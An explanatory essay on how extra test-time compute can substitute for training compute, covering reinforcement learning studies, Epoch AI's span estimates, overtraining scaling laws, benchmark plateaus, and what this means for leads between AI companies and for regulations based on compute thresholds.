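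Suppose a model needs 100 attempts to solve a certain kind of problem. Collecting 10,000 solutions takes a million attempts. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so one pass through the solutions adds the equivalent of 30,000 attempts. If the trained model succeeds on its first attempt, it saves 99 attempts on every later problem, and after about 10,400 problems it has saved as much compute as collection and training used.

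This loop gives a reason to prefer Jones's results to studies like Snell and colleagues', which compare fixed models over a range of questions. Small models can do well in such studies by answering easy questions many times. On hard problems, extra search eventually stops helping, and only a better model can make progress. A company can use its search results to train that better model, so the thinking that uses the most compute may take place inside the company, while customers use a model that has learned from it and needs less compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) makes a related distinction between inference for outside users and inference within a training program, and argues that the effects on AI governance depend heavily on which one grows.

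Jones's experiments support the general idea better than any particular number, because he never varied the amount of search used during training. He measured his exchange rate by varying the search given to finished networks, so it also describes fixed models, though ones with many levels of training.

The loop also needs search to find answers that the model wouldn't give without it, and a way to check them. Hex has both, and so does Lean, where AlphaProof learned from proofs it had found by tree search. Ordinary reinforcement learning for language models has a way to check answers, but usually samples them from the model without a separate search. Whether this training can do what AlphaZero's loop does depends on what it adds to those samples.

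### New abilities or fewer attempts?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The models solved more problems on one attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original versions caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts and then solved more. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead of the version trained with reinforcement learning when both had 128 attempts.

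Lucky guesses don't explain most of this. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K questions that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The original model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

These results fit the idea of an exchange very well. Training once with reinforcement learning helped as much as making tens or hundreds of exactly checked attempts at every question. But the exchange worked only over a limited range, because training mostly raised the chance of solutions the original model could already produce. It also made some rare solutions less likely. If training raises the chance of solving one problem from 2% to 20%, a user needs about a tenth as many attempts, but if it lowers the chance on another from 0.5% to 0.005%, the user needs 100 times as many.

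Longer training can give a different result. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks found solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. Cheng and colleagues found that their trained models usually solved more problems with one attempt and fewer with 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on CodeContests.

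They also sorted answers to 240 questions by strategy. The trained model used an average of 2.7 strategies per question, compared with the original model's 3.2, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 samples. Sixteen samples can easily miss a rare strategy, so these strategies may not have been new. Cheng and colleagues proved that changing the probabilities of existing strategies can by itself make a model solve more or fewer problems within a fixed number of attempts.

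Shen and colleagues could examine this more directly because a chess position has few legal moves. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. After training, the models considered more alternatives but did not look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

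If a model produces a solution rarely enough, sampling will not find it in practice. When training raises a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in ten, no realistic amount of sampling could have replaced that training. But a method that learns only from its own samples would almost never come across such a solution. To learn it, the model needs easier problems that lead up to the hard one, a search that guides it to the solution, or solutions from another source.

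Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, expanded the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' AIME results, where training a small model on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning worked better than search. Both results show that a model can learn to reproduce compute-intensive reasoning with less compute per answer. But because the reasoning came from a much larger model, they don't show that a model can improve by learning from its own search.

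Gains from distillation and reinforcement learning may also be limited to the subject the model was trained on. When Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma on mathematics solutions written by a Qwen model, Gemma got worse at every kind of task they tested outside mathematics. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests but barely changed them in programming and science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Extra training on mathematics could therefore replace a lot of a model's thinking on the AIME but almost none on a programming task.

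## Does the tradeoff keep its shape as models grow?

An exchange rate helps with forecasting only if it still applies to the next generation of models. As training compute grows, the rate can change, and so can the span (the range over which test-time compute can replace training) and a model's plateau (the level at which more test-time compute stops helping).

Extra attempts can replace only a limited amount of training, because the score levels off as attempts increase. Suppose a model solves 40% of a benchmark with one attempt and levels off at 60% with many, and each tenfold increase in training adds 10 percentage points to the one-attempt score. Extra attempts can then replace a hundredfold increase in training. If a later model starts at 70% and levels off at 80%, they can replace only a tenfold increase, even if the exchange rate is the same.

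### Constant, shrinking and growing spans

In their 2023 report for Epoch AI, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson wrote that the span of the tradeoff stayed constant when developers overtrained language models and shrank in Hex as programs approached perfect play. It seemed to grow when AlphaCode could submit any number of programs. The table gives the largest span for each technique, in orders of magnitude.

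| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute | Effect of more training compute on the span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a language model | 1.2 | 0.7 | none |
| Tree search in Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | shrinks to zero at perfect play |
| Pruning an image model | about 1 | about 1 | grows slightly |
| Sampling programs, ten submissions | 1 | 1.45 | none |
| Sampling programs, unlimited submissions | 4 | 6 | grows |

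The evidence for a growing span is weak. In the AlphaCode fit, the span grows by 0.75 orders of magnitude on both sides for each tenfold increase in training, but that fit extends far beyond its data. The other growing span comes from pruning, which removes a network's least important parameters so that each use takes less compute. In the version Epoch AI studied, developers remove 20% of the remaining parameters, reset the rest to their starting values, train again and repeat. Reducing a network to a tenth of its size this way takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. Larger networks could lose more of their parameters, but Epoch AI thought this was because those networks had overfitted their training data, and didn't expect the same growth on harder tasks.

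The result for ten submissions is also uncertain, since the report later groups this technique with Hex as an example of a shrinking span.

Epoch AI concluded that in most cases the span of the tradeoff would stay constant or shrink as models grow, covering one or two orders of magnitude in both training and inference compute. For tasks that involve several steps of reasoning, it expected 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more inference to replace about 2 of training, or 10 to 32 times more inference for each tenfold cut in training. Combining techniques could extend the span to 2 or 3 orders of magnitude, but techniques that work in the same way interfere with each other, such as overtraining and pruning, which both shrink the model, or tree search and repeated sampling, which both run it many times.

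### How small can an overtrained model be?

The standard formula for a language model's loss helps to explain why the span of overtraining doesn't depend on scale:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experimental results. A smaller model has a larger A/N^α, which a developer can offset by training on more text to reduce B/D^β. But even unlimited text can only reduce B/D^β to zero.

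Suppose α and β are both 0.3 and the original model splits its training compute between size and text as efficiently as possible. The two terms are then equal, and a smaller model needs the following increases in training to reach the same loss.

| Model size | Training text | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| half | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| a fifth | 25 times | 5 times |
| an eighth | 810 times | 100 times |
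| a tenth | 56 million times | 5.6 million times |

A model slightly smaller than a tenth of the original can't reach the same loss with any amount of text. This fraction is the same whether the original is small or huge.

Using constants fitted to real models, Epoch AI estimated that developers could cut inference compute by a factor of about 5 (0.7 orders of magnitude) by increasing training compute by a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude). At that exchange rate, a model trained with 10 times less compute would need about 4 times more inference compute to perform as well.

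Developers have used much of this span. Roberts and colleagues note that Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and Google trained its 7-billion-parameter Gemma on 6 trillion. That is about 290 and 860 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 under the usual rule. With exponents of 0.3, Gemma would reach about the same loss as a 28-billion-parameter model trained under that rule, but its training would take nearly three times as much compute.

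Epoch AI cites a comparison of two model families, Cerebras-GPT and the more heavily trained Pythia, to show how much a model must be used before overtraining is worthwhile. Cerebras-GPT was more efficient up to about 200 billion generated tokens (200 million answers of 1,000 tokens each), and Pythia was more efficient beyond that.

### Training a model for repeated sampling

Roberts and colleagues added the number of attempts, k, to the formula:

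L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The loss is now the negative logarithm of pass@k, averaged over questions. G and γ are also fitted constants. With an inference budget of C operations per token, a model can make k = C/(2N) attempts. Halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts, which reduces the last term but increases A/N^α.

The team fitted this Train-to-Test law to 106 snapshots of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They used eight simple tasks: four standard tests and four sets of questions written by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Overtrained models did best at every level of training compute. The table compares the best overtrained model with the best conventional one on four of the tasks, with the same training compute and an inference budget of 2 billion operations per token.

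| Task | Overtrained model | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a passage's last word | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Easy science questions | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

At this budget, the 37-million-parameter model makes 27 attempts and the 901-million-parameter model makes one. The larger model is also a weak baseline, because the shared training budget gave it only about 5 tokens per parameter. But on the last-word task, the conventional model was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter and solved little more than half as many problems as the overtrained one.

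If a developer plans to use a fixed budget per answer, following the usual rule can make a larger training run perform worse, because the rule calls for a larger model that can make fewer attempts. Overtraining was still the better choice after fine-tuning, but the recommended degree was somewhat lower, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. After one kind of fine-tuning, the best overtrained model answered 66.8% of a set of science questions, compared with 57.6% for the best conventional model.

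All of these scores assume a perfect judge that uses no compute. If a judge with 901 million parameters had to read every answer, the 37-million-parameter model could make only about one attempt within the same budget instead of 27, and the advantage from repeated sampling would disappear. The team also extended its curves to 10²⁵ operations, almost 400,000 times the 2.56 × 10¹⁹ in its largest training runs. Within the experiment's range, the formula fitted without the overtrained models predicted those models' results with an average error of only 2.8%.

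In this formula, going from one attempt to unlimited attempts reduces the loss by G for every model. That makes the span grow with scale, because each further tenfold increase in training removes less loss. Suppose the part of the loss that training can still remove is 1 unit and falls in proportion to training compute to the power 0.15, as it does when α and β are 0.3. If G is 0.5, unlimited attempts can make up for a cut in training of

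1.5^(1/0.15) ≈ 15 times

For a model trained with 1,000 times more compute, the removable part is only 0.355 units, and unlimited attempts can make up for cutting training compute by a factor of about 350. Hex also has an additive formula, but its span shrinks because play can't get better than perfect.

### When training changes the value of an attempt

Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studies a simple mathematical model in which training changes how much each further attempt helps. A program learns a linear formula from n noisy examples, where the answers vary widely for some inputs and barely at all for others. For each new input, the program makes one prediction and succeeds if at least one of k randomly drawn answers falls close enough to it. Language models instead make k predictions for one correct answer, but Levi argues that this doesn't change how quickly the failure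 rate falls as k grows.

The failure rate falls roughly in proportion to k^(−b), where

b = min{b_max, g(n)}

g(n) rises as training reduces the program's error. The limit b_max depends on how common very noisy inputs are. Training therefore makes the curve steeper until b reaches the limit. More training still lowers the failure rate after that, but it no longer changes the slope.

Suppose training raises b from 0.25 to 0.5 and the failure rate is exactly k^(−b). The table shows how many attempts each version needs.

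| Failure rate | Attempts with less training | Attempts with more training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In this case the exchange rate varies, because the less trained version falls further behind as the target gets harder. Once the slopes of both versions have reached their limit, b_max, the curves are parallel on logarithmic axes and the exchange rate is the same at every failure rate. Levi therefore recommends using compute for training until the slope is close to b_max, and then using it for more attempts.

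This could explain why Epoch AI's AlphaCode curves get steeper with training, while the curves from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues are nearly parallel. The AlphaCode models may have been short of the limit and the other models close to it, though nobody has tested this on both sets of models together.

Levi found the predicted pattern in simulations and in two tests with real data, one on images that people label differently and one on a model trained to imitate another model's answers to GSM8K problems. Roberts and colleagues also tried a second formula in which training can change the slope. Its average error on the overtrained models was 8.4%, compared with 2.8% for the formula with a fixed term for attempts. This mildly favours the fixed term, but the two formulas predict different quantities, and it's hard to judge the slope over thousands of attempts from a model that makes only 27.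 Levi's model assumes a perfect verifier, so its rule for dividing compute doesn't apply directly when a fallible judge chooses the answer.

### Do newer models have later plateaus?

Developers rarely publish how much training compute their leading models used, so tests of these models mostly compare generations. ARC Prize's results for the o3 preview cover two budgets but only one model. McFadyen and colleagues show more clearly how the curves change from one generation to the next. They counted a score as having levelled off if, at the end of the test, it was rising by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

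| Benchmark | Largest budget in tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 10 million | all six models still improving |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | 50 million | all ten models still improving |
| 32-step simulated cyberattack | 100 million | three of five still improving |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | the two oldest levelled off earlier, and newer ones generally kept improving |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | most levelled off, all of them beyond 64,000 tokens |
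| HealthBench | 10 million | all six levelled off within 16,000 tokens |

The plateau moves most clearly on FrontierMath, but the team used only 12 of its problems. In the simulated attack, the oldest model levelled off at a low score and the newest at a high one. A later plateau therefore doesn't always mean a better model, because a very good model can run out of problems to solve and level off sooner.

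Later models solved problems that earlier ones couldn't on all six benchmarks the team analysed this way. They solved problems more consistently on five of the six, but used fewer tokens per solved problem on only four. Progress therefore came mainly from solving more problems, and solving them more reliably, rather than from using fewer tokens on the same ones. An exchange rate misses much of this because it can only compare the compute two models need for a score that both can reach.

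The change also depends on how a model uses its budget. On all five main benchmarks, newer models gained less from dividing a fixed budget among ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Repeated sampling may therefore be getting less useful while long, continuous work gets more useful. If so, the span would shrink across model generations when measured by sampling but grow when measured by longer work.

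In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argues that performance depends more on test-time compute as models become more capable. This is to be expected if better models can keep making progress for longer before they level off. The FrontierMath results support his claim, but the HealthBench results show that it doesn't hold for every task.

AISI's cybersecurity measurements allow a rough estimate of how many more tokens a weaker model needs to match a stronger one. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the leading model could complete grew from 2 hours of human work to 14, and the length for another recent model grew from 40 minutes to 4 hours. If each model improved steadily between the two budgets, the weaker one needed about 6 times as many tokens as the leading one to reach 2 hours and about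 7 times as many to reach 4. The exchange rate therefore stayed nearly constant over this range, even though the gap between the models grew from 1.3 hours to 10. AISI gives no training compute for either model, so these multiples can't be converted into a rate for a tenfold cut in training.

A small token limit can also make progress look slower. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper, which would shorten the earlier doubling time to roughly 3 months. About 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, so models could not complete them within the smaller limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the company Irregular, also concludes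 that evaluators need large token budgets to measure recent models' abilities.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools. Those limits may explain the difference, but so may the fact that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of test. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration.

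### How long does an expensive lead last?

At the upper end of the usual range, extra test-time compute replaces two orders of magnitude of training compute, which was roughly the difference between successive GPT models when Epoch AI made its estimates. A company with the best available model could therefore get about one model generation ahead on some tasks, but only for a small number of problems.

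The lead lasts until developers can train a model that performs equally well with ordinary use. Suppose test-time compute replaces a factor s of training compute, and the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. With no increase in competitors' training budgets, the lead lasts

log s / log g

years. Estimates of g vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about 3 for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and puts the figure for 2023 to 2025 at 16 to 60 with later stages of training included. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6.

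| Yearly fall in the training compute needed | Lead worth 10 times the training | Lead worth 100 times the training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

These times are shorter if competitors also increase their training compute. If they double it every year, a sixfold yearly gain becomes twelvefold, and a lead equivalent to ten times as much training lasts 11 months instead of 15.

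The highest estimates come from MIRI, which drew its trend through only the models that had used the least training compute to reach each level of capability. This is a reasonable way to estimate how soon the most efficient competitor could catch up, but a typical competitor would take longer. The estimates also rely on outsiders' figures for training compute, which can be badly wrong.

A company can renew its lead by applying extra compute to each new model, so the gap between the best possible result and an ordinary one can persist even as other developers catch up and the price of any particular result falls. Safety evaluators who use extra compute to preview the abilities of later models will miss some of them. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, later models solved some problems that earlier models had failed to solve reliably at any budget.

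### What a limit on training compute misses

Suppose a regulation applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, two years later developers can reach the same capability with a thirty-sixth of the compute, or 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If extra test-time compute can replace another factor of ten in training compute, a model trained with 2.8 × 10²³ operations, 360 times below the limit, can match the original on some tasks. It would be 90 times below the limit if algorithms improved threefold a year, and 36,000 times below if they improved sixtyfold.

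Algorithmic progress therefore weakens such a limit further each year, while the usual span adds a roughly fixed factor of 10 to 100. The span matters sooner, because anyone with the trained model can use extra test-time compute immediately. A small model that needs 15 times the compute per answer may still be a cheap way to find a single software vulnerability.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Another Anthropic founder, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to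 McCandlish, people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. An outside regulator could therefore also misjudge which models exceed a compute limit.

One alternative is to limit what training achieves rather than how much compute it uses. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations doesn't. But Kaplan points out that the loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning.

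Pretraining loss also stays the same however much compute a trained model uses to answer a question. A limit that included test-time compute would have to refer to a model's performance at a stated budget, or to the whole curve of performance against compute. Brown proposes such curves for evaluations, and wants companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic use of large amounts of compute. Testing every model with hundreds of millions of tokens per task would be expensive, so AISI is looking for ways to predict those results from smaller runs. It is also trying to define the smallest budget at which a test is informative, by checking when extra compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.
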